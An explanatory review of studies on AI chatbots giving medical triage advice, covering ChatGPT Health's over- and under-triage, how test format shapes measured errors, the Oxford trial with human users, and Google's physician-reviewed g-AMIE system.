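In 83 of 128 responses (65 percent) to patients who could have stayed at home, ChatGPT Health recommended more care than they needed. It mostly told these patients to book a doctor's appointment and sent none of them to the emergency department. The over-triage rate was 34 percent when the message included test results and examination findings, and 95 percent when it did not. Most people at home don't have these findings, so the higher figure is probably closer to the rate in ordinary use.

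One of these patients was a 24-year-old with a three-day sore throat and a slight fever. Given only the symptoms, ChatGPT Health advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours in 13 of 16 responses, often because it could not rule out strep throat, a bacterial infection. When the message also included a negative strep test and a normal blood count, it recommended home care every time. Its caution had a medical reason, but sending most people with sore throats to a doctor does little to reduce demand for appointments.

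A reassuring remark from a friend or relative had a smaller effect than the paper's summary suggests. In borderline cases, ChatGPT Health gave something other than its usual answer in 32 of 240 responses with such a remark and 8 of 240 without one, a difference that is unlikely to be chance. But only 21 of those 40 changed answers were less urgent than the usual one, and 30 of the 32 that followed a remark were still within the range the doctors accepted. In the clear-cut urgent and emergency cases, ChatGPT Health under-triaged slightly less often with the remark (15 of 112 responses) than without it (20 of 112), but this difference could easily be chance.

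The team found no significant effect of race or sex, but the test was too small to rule one out. Its results are compatible with an under-triage rate for Black patients from about 8 percentage points lower to 14 points higher than for white patients.

ChatGPT can also display a "Help is available" notice with a link to the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline in the United States. When a 27-year-old described suicidal thoughts with a specific method in mind, the notice appeared in all 16 responses, but it appeared in none after the team added normal laboratory results to the same message. The laboratory results were irrelevant to the risk of suicide, and ChatGPT Health recommended care within 24 to 48 hours in both versions.

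After a reviewer asked whether this was a one-off, the team wrote five more scenarios about suicidal thoughts. Across both versions of all seven scenarios, the notice appeared at least once for only four of the 14 vignettes. In one scenario, adding laboratory results raised the number of responses with the notice from 7 of 16 to 16 of 16. Laboratory results therefore do not always suppress the notice, and its appearance was hard to predict.

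The Mount Sinai press release *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) quotes a senior author, Girish Nadkarni, as saying that the alerts were "inverted relative to clinical risk". The counts support this only weakly. Alerts appeared in 16 of 96 responses to patients who had a suicide method in mind and in 23 of 96 responses to patients with active suicidal thoughts but no method. In each group, all the alerts came from a single scenario. There is much stronger evidence that the alerts were unreliable than that they appeared more often for patients at lower risk.

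### Does the format cause the errors?

An OpenAI spokesperson told Pulse, a British magazine for doctors, that the company welcomed independent research but that the study did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health. The spokesperson also said that OpenAI continuously updates the model. Mount Sinai says the team plans to test later versions. OpenAI's usual disclaimer about diagnosis and treatment also covers ChatGPT Health, according to Healthcare Brew (2026), but it does not refute the finding about urgency, because OpenAI said in its launch announcement that the product would help recommend how urgently users should follow up with a clinician.

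Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested the complaint about typical use in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. They gave the same 60 vignettes to six other models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, using only the variant of each in which the patient was a white man with no reassuring relative and no trouble getting care. They kept the medical facts the same but changed how the message was worded and how the model could reply.

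The models were tested in three formats: the original Mount Sinai prompt, a message in a patient's own style that they answered freely, and the same message with a single-letter answer required. Each model answered every case twice, and two AI models separately converted each free answer into a letter. The table shows how many answers to the four emergency vignettes were less urgent than D. It gives both counts where the two AI judges differed.

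| Emergency vignette | ChatGPT Health, original prompt, 16 variants | Six models, original prompt | Six models, patient's style, free answer | Six models, patient's style, one letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma, symptoms only | 15 of 16 | 8 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 10 of 12 |
| Asthma, with test results | 13 of 16 | 0 of 12 | 5 or 4 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 0 of 16 | 0 of 12 | 9 or 6 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
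| Diabetic ketoacidosis, with test results | 5 of 16 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Under-triage rate | 52% | 17% | 50% | 21% |

This 17 percent is unrelated to the 17 percent from pooling the Mount Sinai emergencies. In a fourth format, the researchers kept the Mount Sinai wording but removed the rules about how to answer, and the under-triage rate was 35 percent.

Free answers did worst largely because the scale has no letter for "today". For the diabetic patient without test results, the models typically wrote that this looked like ketoacidosis and told the patient to check glucose and ketones now, get seen today, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or checking was impossible. For the asthma patient without test results, they advised being seen within hours, at an urgent care clinic or an emergency department. The AI judges had instructions to score the main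 recommendation and ignore any conditions attached to it, so they chose C, care within 24 to 48 hours, which counted as a miss. No free answer to the four emergency vignettes scored lower than C.

Whether such advice is a dangerous error depends on what the patient does next. Someone with type 1 diabetes who has a glucose meter and ketone strips at home could check their levels and leave for hospital within minutes, but a patient who remembers only "get seen today" might book an appointment for the late afternoon. A test that ends after one reply doesn't show which of these would happen.

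By an automated keyword count, 60 percent of all the free-form answers made the decision to seek more urgent care depend on something the model did not know, and 37 percent asked the patient a question. Fraile Navarro and colleagues argue that the test scores such a reply as final advice when it is the start of a conversation. They want tests with scripted patient replies, so that the model can ask its questions before its recommendation is scored.

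They also dispute the answer key. One of them, a doctor with experience in emergency departments and telephone or video triage, reviewed a sample of the answers without seeing the scores. The doctor did not think the emergency department was the only defensible choice for an asthma patient who could still speak in full sentences after four inhaler doses. If C is acceptable for asthma, 28 of the 33 Mount Sinai misses would no longer count as misses. That would leave 5 misses in 32 responses about diabetic ketoacidosis, or 16 percent.

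The objection is stronger for the version without test results. In the other version, the patient had raised carbon dioxide and a peak flow (how fast they could breathe out) of 62 percent of their personal best. All six models chose D for that version with the original prompt. Three doctors and two sets of asthma guidelines also supported the Mount Sinai label, while one doctor disagreed with it. But that doctor also disagreed with the key on cases other than asthma. In a second look at 15 contested answers, the doctor's own view of the right urgency fell outside the accepted range nine times. So some of what the test counts as AI error is disagreement between doctors.

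Changing the answer format can shift results in either direction. In an earlier experiment, Fraile Navarro and colleagues wrote their own asthma case and asked each of five models about it 25 times in each format. Three of them, GPT-5.2 and two Gemini models, recommended the emergency department in 0 to 6 of the 25 runs when they had to pick a letter, and in all 25 when they answered freely. The two Claude models recommended it every time in both formats. Based on this experiment, the researchers claimed in an early version of the paper that natural conversation improves the models' performance, but they withdrew the general claim after the Mount Sinai vignettes gave the opposite result.

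Extra instructions can change the score. The researchers added several paragraphs telling the models to reason like an experienced clinician and to separate how serious a condition is from how soon someone must see the patient. GPT-5.3 Instant then gave an acceptable answer for 90 percent of the 60 vignettes, up from 74 percent with free answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell from 81 to 67 percent. The researchers ran this test only once, so the exact figures may not hold.

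The reply cannot show that the Mount Sinai result was wrong, because Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test ChatGPT Health. The product was not available in Australia, where they work, so they used models through the developers' programming interfaces, without whatever instructions and safeguards OpenAI adds to the product. On the one variant of the four emergency vignettes that they used, ChatGPT Health missed one of the four emergencies. They regard this as the fair comparison with their own rates, but it rests on four answers. It also makes ChatGPT Health look better than it should, because that variant happened to be the only one of 16 in which ChatGPT Health sent the asthma patient whose vignette had no test results to the emergency department.

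The reply shows at most that the measured rate depends heavily on the format. It doesn't prove that format alone caused the changes, because the models wrote a new answer in each format, and their advice may have changed along with the way the researchers scored it. Still, the dependence on format means that 52 percent can't be treated as the rate at which chatbots in general miss emergencies.

Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that real users would fare worse than their vignettes suggest, because people leave out symptoms and misapply good advice. An Oxford trial with members of the public supports this argument. Fraile Navarro and colleagues reply that real users can also answer the AI's questions, which the Mount Sinai prompt did not allow it to ask.

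### A test that limits each kind of error

*Patient-Facing AI System for Symptom Guidance Using Simulated Encounters and Physician Review* (Patwardhan, 2026) describes how the health technology company Verily tested its own app, the Personal Health Assistant, which runs on OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. The app interviewed 772 simulated patients, who revealed details only when it asked for them. It then recommended immediate care, a non-urgent appointment or self-care. Panels of five doctors reviewed the same cases without seeing the app's advice, and the most common opinion on each case counted as the correct answer.

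Before looking at the results, Verily set a separate limit for each kind of error:

| Error | Result | Rate | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent patient sent to less urgent care | 28 of 406 | 6.9% | 5% |
| Non-urgent patient told to use self-care | 56 of 305 | 18.4% | 15% |
| Patient sent to more urgent care than needed | 40 of 364 | 11.0% | 30% |

To pass each test, the app had to keep its error rate below the limit, even after allowing for statistical uncertainty. It failed both tests of under-triage and easily passed the test of over-triage, a difference that its overall accuracy of 84 percent doesn't show. Verily may be able to reduce under-triage by making the app more cautious, since it needlessly escalated far fewer patients than the company was willing to accept.

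The limits are partly a matter of judgement, because Patwardhan found no agreed standard for remote triage of adults and based the 5 percent limit partly on guidance for trauma surgeons. The mix of patients was also artificial, with more than half needing urgent care.

The doctors disagreed on most of the urgent cases that the app missed. The app missed 3 of the 312 cases that every doctor on the panel called urgent (1 percent) and 25 of the other 94 urgent cases (27 percent). Some of these misses may have been reasonable differences of opinion, like the dispute over the asthma patient, but patients most need good advice when a case is unclear.

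The result has some credibility because the developer set the limits itself and published its product's failure to meet them. However, the patients were simulated, and Patwardhan cautions that the results may not carry over to real users.

### Newer models and hospital records

A model's age affects how well it performs, but old and new results are hard to compare. *Comparison of Diagnostic and Triage Accuracy of Ada Health and WebMD* compared the systems with independent doctors on 37 emergency department patients. ChatGPT 3.5 gave unsafe triage advice for 15 patients (41 percent) and ChatGPT 4.0 for eight (22 percent). Among the symptom checkers, Ada gave unsafe advice for five and WebMD for seven. With so few patients, the results for ChatGPT 4.0, Ada and WebMD are too close to rank.

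In July 2026, Xiao, Liao and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 on 150 questions about breathing and lung problems (*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*). The models answered in their own words, and two lung specialists rated the answers without knowing which model had written them. The five-level rating scale had a separate level for same-day care, which avoids the gap between C and D in the Mount Sinai scale.

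For the 50 questions that called for an ambulance or an immediate trip to the emergency department, ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 8 percent, Gemini 16 percent and Grok 22 percent. Under-triage rates across all 150 questions were lower (4.7 percent for ChatGPT-5.5) because two-thirds of the questions were less urgent. The share of all answers with a major safety error was 3 percent for ChatGPT-5.5, 6 percent for Gemini and 10 percent for Grok.

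These rates are far below ChatGPT Health's 28 misses in 32 responses to the asthma patient, but the questions and scoring differed, so the gap does not measure progress since January. ChatGPT-5.5's 8 percent is 4 answers out of 50, which is compatible with a true rate of roughly 2 to 19 percent. When Xiao and colleagues asked every question a second time, the clinical content of the two answers was consistent for 94 percent of questions with ChatGPT-5.5, 89 percent with Gemini and 85 percent with Grok. A user normally sees only one answer. The companies may have changed their models between the two rounds, which would explain some of the differences.

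*Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (Heerschap, Foote and colleagues, 2026) tested two triage tools on a larger sample of 10,030 cases from MIMIC-IV, a research database of hospital records. One tool was an LLM with written instructions, and the other added a set of rules. The study compared the tools' ratings with each patient's recorded level on the Emergency Severity Index, a five-level scale used in US emergency departments, where level 1 is the most urgent.

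The plain LLM under-triaged 13 percent of cases and over-triaged 29 percent. Adding the rules raised under-triage to 30 percent and left over-triage almost the same, at 27 percent. The rules also made the tool more consistent, but that doesn't guarantee safety, since a tool can repeat the same mistake every time. In a separate check on 40 cases, the tool with rules gave the same severity level in all 20 repeat runs of every case, which the plain LLM did not.

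Both tools did worst with the sickest patients, those at level 1. The plain LLM rated 67 percent of them as less urgent than they were, and the tool with rules did so for 85 percent. When the plain LLM made this error, it almost always chose level 2, which still means that the patient should be seen quickly. The tool with rules put 45 percent of level 1 patients at level 3 or lower, where they could face a long wait. These rates are not comparable to the 52 percent for ChatGPT Health, because these patients were already in an emergency department and the tools were ranking them for treatment there. A level 2 rating in a hospital is a much smaller error than telling someone at home to wait a day or two.

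## Why do people get worse advice from a chatbot than its test scores suggest?

A written test case gives the AI system the symptoms, but someone who is ill at home has to work out which symptoms to mention and then decide what to do with the answer. In a randomised trial at Oxford University, chatbots that did well on written cases were of little help to the people using them.

### The Oxford trial

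*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, published by Bean, Payne and colleagues in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026, reports a trial with 1,298 adults in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and revised them until they agreed whether the best response to each was self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, accident and emergency, or an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that could explain each scenario.

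Participants imagined being the patient in up to two scenarios, and for each one they chose a disposition and named the conditions they had in mind. The researchers randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups talked to a chatbot running on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+ for as long as they liked. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, which for most people was a search engine or a trusted site such as the NHS website. Each group supplied 600 answers.

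The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the three models. The participants' figures in this table are upper limits for all three chatbot groups.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one while chatting with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant names one afterwards | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
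| Model alone picks the right disposition | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant picks the right disposition | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

Across all four groups, participants chose the right disposition 43 percent of the time, and the chatbot users did no better than the control group. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. All four groups tended to choose care that was less urgent than the patient needed.

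The largest fall, from 95 percent to about a third, was in diagnosis. Triage accuracy fell from an average of 56 percent to about 43, and the fall for Llama 3 was small enough to be due to chance. The scoring of diagnoses also favoured answers that listed more conditions, because naming any one condition on the doctors' list was enough and wrong guesses were not penalised. Participants named only 1.33 conditions on average, so a model that listed five would have had more chances to be right.

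The researchers preregistered the trial, filing their design and analysis plan before collecting data. To help explain the results, they later added the tests of the models alone. The comparison with the control group is therefore the firmer finding.

Still, the table shows roughly where correct diagnoses were lost. The models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69 percent of conversations on average, 26 points below their score when given the full scenario. The share of participants who named a relevant condition in their answer was at least another 34 points lower.

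### Where the conversations went wrong

Bean and colleagues closely read 30 of the 1,800 chatbot conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message contained only part of the necessary information. The participant mentioned more symptoms later in seven of those 16 conversations, sometimes in response to a question from the model, but never did in the other nine.

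One participant, playing a patient with gallstones, did not tell Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came, any of which might have pointed to gallstones. AAP's *Not a real doctor* reports that a participant who described gallstones was told the problem might be indigestion or reflux.

People often leave out details because they don't know which ones matter. Bean told KIOS that doctors learn to ask about symptoms patients might not realise they should mention. Several participants also asked closed questions, such as "Could this be related to stress?", which limited what the chatbot was likely to say.

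Similar problems occur outside experiments. *What's Up, Doc?* (Paruchuri, Aziz and colleagues, 2025) analysed 11,000 real health conversations with chatbots and found that in some, users left out context or asked leading questions. Users sent 25,000 messages in total, a little over two per conversation, which leaves little room for the series of questions a nurse would ask.

The two people who got opposite advice about the same headache were playing a 20-year-old student whose pain came on suddenly at the cinema. The cause was a subarachnoid haemorrhage, which is bleeding around the brain. Both told GPT-4o about the headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. According to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*, one wrote of having "suddenly developed the worst headache ever", and GPT-4o advised immediate medical attention. The other wrote of a "terrible headache",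 and GPT-4o suggested a migraine and rest in a dark, quiet room. (KIOS gives the second reply as aspirin and staying home, but the paper also describes advice to lie down in a dark room.)

Adam Mahdi, the trial's senior author, told Science News that nobody knows why such subtle changes altered the response so much. But only one of the two messages said that the headache had come on suddenly, which is a classic sign of a bleed rather than a migraine. The other participant left this out, although it was in the first line of the scenario. Even without it, GPT-4o had enough information to suggest a possible emergency. A severe headache with a stiff neck and sensitivity to light can mean meningitis, which also needs emergency care and was on the doctors' list for this scenario.

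When a model mentioned the right condition, it often mentioned wrong ones too. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34 percent of these were on the doctors' list, compared with 39 percent of the conditions that participants finally named. Participants therefore picked out correct conditions only slightly more often than if they had chosen from the chatbot's suggestions at random.

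In two of the 30 transcripts, the model began with a correct response but added incorrect ones after the participant gave more details. In two others, it wrote mainly about a single term in the message, such as "Saudi Arabia", that was not central to the problem. In one conversation, the model gave part of an American phone number and then recommended the Australian emergency number.

Some people judged the advice by how confident the chatbot sounded. One participant explained a choice by writing that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Confidence is a poor guide because chatbots can also sound confident when they suggest wrong diagnoses, as the patient safety organisation ECRI warned in a January report described by Science News. But users can sometimes correct a chatbot's mistake. When Llama 3 misinterpreted the symptoms of renal colic, the pain caused by a kidney stone, the participant steered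 it back and reached a correct conclusion.

The participants were not ill. Ethan Goh, who leads a network at Stanford University that evaluates medical AI, said in CNA's *Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* that people may ask about their own health differently. Real patients can answer questions that a scenario does not cover, and they have more reason to read the reply carefully than someone paid £2.25 to take part. However, the participants had a written account of their symptoms and medical history in front of them, while a frightened patient has to remember it all.

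### Why simulated patients miss the problem

Developers can test a conversation without recruiting anyone by having a second AI system play the patient. Verily tested its symptom app this way.

Bean and colleagues checked whether this works by repeating their experiment with GPT-4o in place of the participants. The simulated patients chose the right disposition 57 percent of the time and named a relevant condition 61 percent of the time, both higher than the human participants' rates. They were also much more uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right disposition or none did.

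Scenarios that were easy for the simulated patients were not reliably easy for people. The two groups' scores were only weakly related for dispositions and unrelated for conditions. Multiple-choice exam questions about the same conditions did not predict people's scores any better. In several cases, a model scored above 80 percent on the questions while people using it scored below 20 percent. Verily's app might therefore miss more urgent cases with human users than it did in the simulation, although a more realistic simulated patient than the Oxford study's could give a closer estimate.

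### Have newer chatbots closed the gap?

The trial ran from August to October 2024, so its models were old by the time the results appeared. An OpenAI spokesperson, citing internal data, told CNA that the company's current models are significantly better at health questions than the one in the trial. One of the trial's researchers, a GP, argues in Business Standard's *AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself* that studies of newer versions suggest the same problems remain.

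No one seems to have published a repeat of the trial with 2026 models. Better medical knowledge alone might not change the result much, because the 2024 models already named a relevant condition almost every time they had the whole scenario. It would matter more if newer models were better at getting the whole story from the patient.

*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) tested this in July with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. It used four scripts in which the patient's first message was vague and often sounded harmless. One patient began with "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisoning". Two messages later, the patient mentioned a "sugar problem" and a skipped injection, which together suggested diabetic ketoacidosis.

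Nine of the 12 first replies gave home-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. For the vomiting patient, none of the three models' first replies included a question about long-term illness or regular medication. Once the patient mentioned the skipped insulin, all three models identified the danger and recommended more urgent care.

Hua and colleagues then added a short instruction telling the models to ask the questions most likely to change the urgency before giving advice. The models stopped giving early home-care advice, but they still didn't reliably ask the question that mattered. In another version of the test, a simulated patient revealed medical facts only when asked about them. Diabetes came up in one of three conversations without the instruction and in none of three with it, until the script made the patient mention the insulin. The models did better with a patient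 whose calf hurt after a long car ride, a possible blood clot, and the ride came up in all six conversations.

In this small demonstration, the researchers ran each script once per model and condition, scored the transcripts themselves and used no human patients. The results show that some 2026 models can fail to ask for a decisive fact, but not how often this happens.

A question can also come too late in the answer. When Hua and colleagues typed the same vomiting message into ChatGPT itself, the reply did include a question about major medical conditions, but only at the end of a long answer that began by suggesting sips of water and plain toast. A patient who felt too ill to read to the end would have missed it. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of triage advice for patients, includes a similar answer to a dizzy user, who needed only to answer a clarifying question that came last.

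Google has tested chatbots designed to ask questions first. In *Towards Better Health Conversations*, Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025) compared one they built, Wayfinding AI, with an ordinary chatbot in a randomised, blinded study. Participants rated Wayfinding AI as more helpful, more relevant and better tailored to their concerns. But people can like a chatbot that hasn't improved their decisions. In the Oxford trial, GPT-4o users were more likely than the control group to say they would recommend LLMs for medical purposes, although their choices of care were no better.

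A much larger trial, *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), also relied on ratings. Researchers invited 5,960 US adults on the Google Health app to join a trial comparing a basic chatbot with two versions of an agent that helped users prepare for a doctor's visit. Clinicians rated the agents' conversations as more comprehensive than the basic chatbot's and about as safe. Users of the agents more often felt prepared and confident about what to ask. But the task was to prepare for a visit, so the trial couldn't show whether an agent would get someone to hospital who would otherwise have stayed at home.

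Google's AMIE also asks questions first. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), which appears to be a later account of the Boston clinic study, reports that the supervising physicians corrected or added to as many as six of the 98 conversations. The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether AMIE's questions led to better decisions.

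Developers could instead stop the model from choosing which questions to ask. *Multi-agent Self-triage System with Medical Flowcharts* (2025) describes a chatbot that uses 100 flowcharts from the American Medical Association. It followed them with 99 percent accuracy in simulated conversations. However, in about one in 20 tests, the right flowchart wasn't among the system's top three choices, and a patient who starts on the wrong one may get the wrong questions. The Oxford results are a good reason to test such a system with people before relying on it.

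*The weakest link in AI health advice is the patient–AI model conversation* (Flashman, 2026) argues for teaching the public how to use commercial AI tools. Such teaching could lead people to ask fewer closed questions and give more detail, but it is less likely to help a woman with a sore calf realise that her contraceptive pill is relevant.

### What a reviewing clinician would need

Suppose the vomiting patient had never mentioned diabetes and the AI had sent a clinician a summary for approval. The summary would describe an adult who had been vomiting since the night before and suspected food poisoning. The clinician might reasonably approve advice to rest and sip fluids, and nothing in the summary would show that the AI had never asked about diabetes.

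A clinician with the full transcript could notice the missing question, but would also need a way to contact the patient for the answer before approving the advice. The second headache conversation would have been easier to correct because the transcript already included the stiff neck and sensitivity to light. Even a summary would have been enough if it had kept those details.

A summary could also list what the AI did not find out. In the vomiting case, Hua and colleagues wanted the summary to state that blood glucose and ketones were still unknown. With their instruction, the models produced a structured summary in 10 of 12 scripted conversations, but the researchers did not rate how complete or useful the summaries were. The list would help least with the most dangerous omissions, because a model that never raised diabetes would probably leave it off the list too.

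Having a clinician approve the right answer may not be enough either, because many participants in the Oxford trial failed to name a relevant condition that the chatbot had mentioned. If the approved message lists three possible diagnoses and two possible courses of action, the patient still has to choose between them. Cutting the message to one course of action and the reason for it would probably be safer, although the trial did not test this.

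## How does a clinician check AI advice before the patient sees it, and what have trials found?

Google's g-AMIE ("guardrailed AMIE") is a version of AMIE that withholds advice until a physician approves it. Google has described this validation gate in enough detail to follow step by step, but so far only actors playing patients have used the system. In most studies with real patients, clinicians instead watched the exchange live or checked messages just after they went out. None of the studies described below compared reviewed advice with the same advice sent unreviewed, so none directly measured how much harm the review prevents.

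### From the first question to the released message

An AI agent built on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash model interviews the patient, first taking a history that covers the main complaint, other symptoms, past illnesses, medicines and family history. Before each reply, it updates a running summary and uses it to decide what to ask next. Once it has enough information for a provisional list of diagnoses, or reaches a limit on the number of turns, it asks questions that could tell those diagnoses apart and revises the list after each answer. At the end, it shows the patient its summary, invites corrections and questions, and explains that a physician will receive the transcript.

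The agent has instructions not to give individual medical advice, but a model trained to be helpful may still offer a diagnosis when a worried patient presses for one. A second agent therefore screens every reply before the patient sees it. Vedadi and colleagues define individual medical advice as a diagnosis for this patient or a recommendation tailored to them, such as a test, a medicine, a referral or a change in lifestyle. If the second agent finds any, it rewrites the reply up to three times per turn, a limit meant to keep the patient from waiting too long.

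This screening checks whether a reply contains advice, not whether the advice is right. "Go to the emergency department now" appears to fit the definition whether it is right or wrong, so the component that stops AMIE from giving a patient bad advice could also block correct urgent advice.

After the chat, a third agent writes a note in the SOAP format that doctors commonly use. The letters stand for subjective (what the patient reports), objective (measurements and test results), assessment (the likely diagnoses) and plan (what to do next). The agent writes the parts in that order, then drafts a message to the patient. Each part builds on the ones before it, so an omission in an early part can distort the later ones. In one case AMIE overlooked a patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and then described an inflamed gallbladder, which typically causes pain there, as less likely.

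### The review screen

Ten outpatient physicians helped design the physician's screen, called the clinician cockpit. In hour-long interviews, they asked for a note in SOAP format that they could edit in full, and for access to the original conversation. The finished screen shows the transcript on the left, the note in the middle and the message to the patient on the right. The physician can edit everything except the transcript, and then either releases the message or sends a standard one that arranges a follow-up consultation.

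Physicians who used the screen told the researchers that these choices were too limited. They wanted more ways to escalate a patient's care and to contact the patient directly. A physician who needs one more fact, such as a blood glucose reading, has to decide without it or arrange a consultation to get it.

The notes' length is another problem. AMIE wrote considerably more than human clinicians did, and its notes took slightly longer to review. Physicians often shortened them by deleting AMIE's explanation of why it favoured some diagnoses over others. This saves the next reader time, but it can also make a mistake harder to catch. For example, if the note said gallbladder inflammation was unlikely because the patient had no pain in that area, a physician could check the transcript and see that the patient had reported pain there.

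In the Boston clinic study, Brodeur and colleagues found that AMIE's confidence rose as a conversation went on and had no association with whether its diagnosis was correct, so a screen could not use it to flag the drafts that needed the closest reading. They also doubt that showing the model's reasoning would help physicians diagnose more accurately, and they did not give it to the clinic's staff, mainly because it was too long to read before an appointment.

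### The trial with actors

Vedadi and colleagues tested this review process on 60 written scenarios. Each actor played the same patient in three text chats: one with g-AMIE, one with an early-career primary care physician, and one with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant (clinicians who, in the United States, often work under a physician's supervision). The 20 physicians, ten nurse practitioners and ten physician assistants had to follow the same rules as g-AMIE, taking a history without giving advice and then writing a note and a draft message.

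Another 20 primary care physicians, with a median of 12 years' experience, reviewed the drafts on the cockpit screen. They did not know whether a person or an AI had written each draft, and were instructed to act as if they were responsible for the patient's outcome. Nineteen more physicians then rated the results.

| | g-AMIE | Early-career physicians | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
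|---|---|---|---|
| Chats without individual medical advice | 90% | 72% | 92% |
| Warning-sign questions covered | 64% | 40% | 52% |
| Draft message approved, with or without edits | 93% | 80% | 93% |
| Correct diagnosis ranked first, by an AI judge | 82% | 53% | 63% |
| Favourable rating for overall quality after review | 68% | 35% | 43% |

AMIE's notes therefore led to better results after review than the human groups' notes. Its advantage was much smaller in planning what the patient should do next, which matters more for triage. According to the AI judge, AMIE's plans included 39 percent of the steps the scenarios called for, compared with 33 and 34 percent for the human groups. AMIE did about as well as the nurse practitioners and physician assistants at escalating patients to a higher level of care, and better than the early-career physicians.

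The comparison with people is weak evidence of how good clinicians are. Physicians normally work towards a diagnosis while questioning the patient, and they are free to discuss it. In this study they had to withhold it and consult entirely by typing, without training in text consultations or in the rules about advice. Vedadi and colleagues caution that the study probably underestimates clinicians and does not reproduce any existing way of working. Alphabet, Google's parent company, funded the study.

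The count of chats without advice is also imprecise, because one rater judged each conversation. When three raters labelled the replies in 100 older AMIE conversations, they agreed 80 percent of the time. The trial's rater found no AMIE reply that was definitely individual medical advice, so the 10 percent of AMIE chats left out of the count were ones where the rater was unsure.

Reviewing AMIE's work took about 60 percent of the time that physicians had needed for a full text consultation in an earlier study. The two times come from separate studies and measure physicians' working time, not how long a patient would wait for an answer.

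### What the physicians' edits changed

Raters also judged each note and message before and after the physician edited it, which was the closest the trial came to comparing review with no review. The edits produced no statistically significant improvement in the quality of the diagnoses or plans.

Editing AMIE's drafts improved the diagnosis rating in 4 of the 60 scenarios, lowered it in 13 and left it the same in 43. Editing improved the rating more often for the human drafts, in 12 scenarios for the early-career physicians and 10 for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Some of that difference may be regression to the mean, since a good draft has less room to improve and more room to get worse.

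The reviewing physicians saw a clinically significant reason to change AMIE's draft message to the patient in 27 of the 60 scenarios, and they often added tests or a higher level of care. But the raters thought that the physician had failed to edit the message appropriately in 26 scenarios. Both groups were experienced primary care physicians, so the result may partly reflect disagreement among doctors about what a good message contains. The reviewers also had no training for the task and did not know which tests or services their imaginary patient could get.

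The review may have done some good that the ratings did not reflect. The researchers found that physicians consistently corrected details that AMIE had invented or recalled incorrectly. Edits also improved the follow-up arrangements, although they tended to make AMIE's choice of tests worse. Physicians can catch an invented detail relatively easily by comparing the note with the transcript. Whether a patient can safely wait until tomorrow is a matter of judgement, and separate research examines how often reviewers miss that kind of error.

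### One message through the gate

In an invented example, a woman with type 1 diabetes writes at nine in the evening that she has been very thirsty all day and now feels sick. She has early diabetic ketoacidosis and needs to go to the emergency department now, but the AI is about to recommend seeing a doctor in 24 to 48 hours.

If the AI generates this advice during the chat, the screening agent should catch it, because it is a recommendation tailored to her. The agent might miss a vaguer reassurance. In the trial, AMIE told a patient that a fuller log of blood pressure readings would be helpful, "but for now, that's fine", and the rater did not count this as definite advice. If the AI wrote the same thing about a missing ketone reading, the woman could reasonably take it as permission to wait.

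After the chat, the AI drafts a note recording that the patient has type 1 diabetes, thirst, nausea and a high glucose reading, and has not checked her ketones. It suggests a stomach bug and puts "see a doctor in 24 to 48 hours" in the message. The physician has a good chance of catching the error because the facts that point to ketoacidosis are together in a few lines. The physician then changes the message to "go to the emergency department now" and releases it.

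A physician could approve the same advice if the note left out the nausea, much as AMIE's note left out the abdominal pain. Without the nausea, a diabetic patient with thirst and high glucose might seem able to wait a day, and the physician would have to read the transcript to find it. Or the physician might read everything and still accept the draft, either through automation bias or because they believed the patient could be seen the next day.

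A physician who distrusts the draft could still leave the patient at risk by choosing the follow-up consultation. That blocks the unsafe message, but it helps her only if the consultation happens very soon. If nobody opens the case until eight in the morning, she will have gone 11 hours knowing only that a physician would receive the transcript. A service that holds advice until a physician approves it would need a rule that sends patients like her to emergency care without waiting for approval.

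### Live supervision in the Boston clinic

AMIE's study with real patients used live supervision instead of a gate. A physician watched each of the 100 chats under preset stopping rules and never had to stop one. Brodeur and colleagues report that supervisors did make remarks to patients on three occasions. One asked about symptoms to rule out a possible emergency, which the patient turned out not to have. Another explained when the patient should seek emergency care. The third corrected AMIE, which had treated the date of a past operation as if it were in the future. (Live Well News put the number at up to six.)

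Two of the three remarks were about emergencies, so the supervisors sometimes thought AMIE had left something unresolved. But because no patient was sent to emergency care, the study cannot show whether AMIE would recognise a real emergency, or whether a supervisor would notice if it didn't.

The clinic's screening had already removed most of the risk, but it missed two other people. They began a chat and then had to leave the study because they wanted to discuss a pregnancy-related problem and a mental health problem, both of which the study excluded. Their records listed a different reason for the visit. A service that uses the reason patients give when booking to decide which of them an AI may handle would make the same mistake.

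The conversations may also have been safer because the patients knew a physician was following along, which probably discouraged them from testing AMIE or arguing with it about things they had read online.

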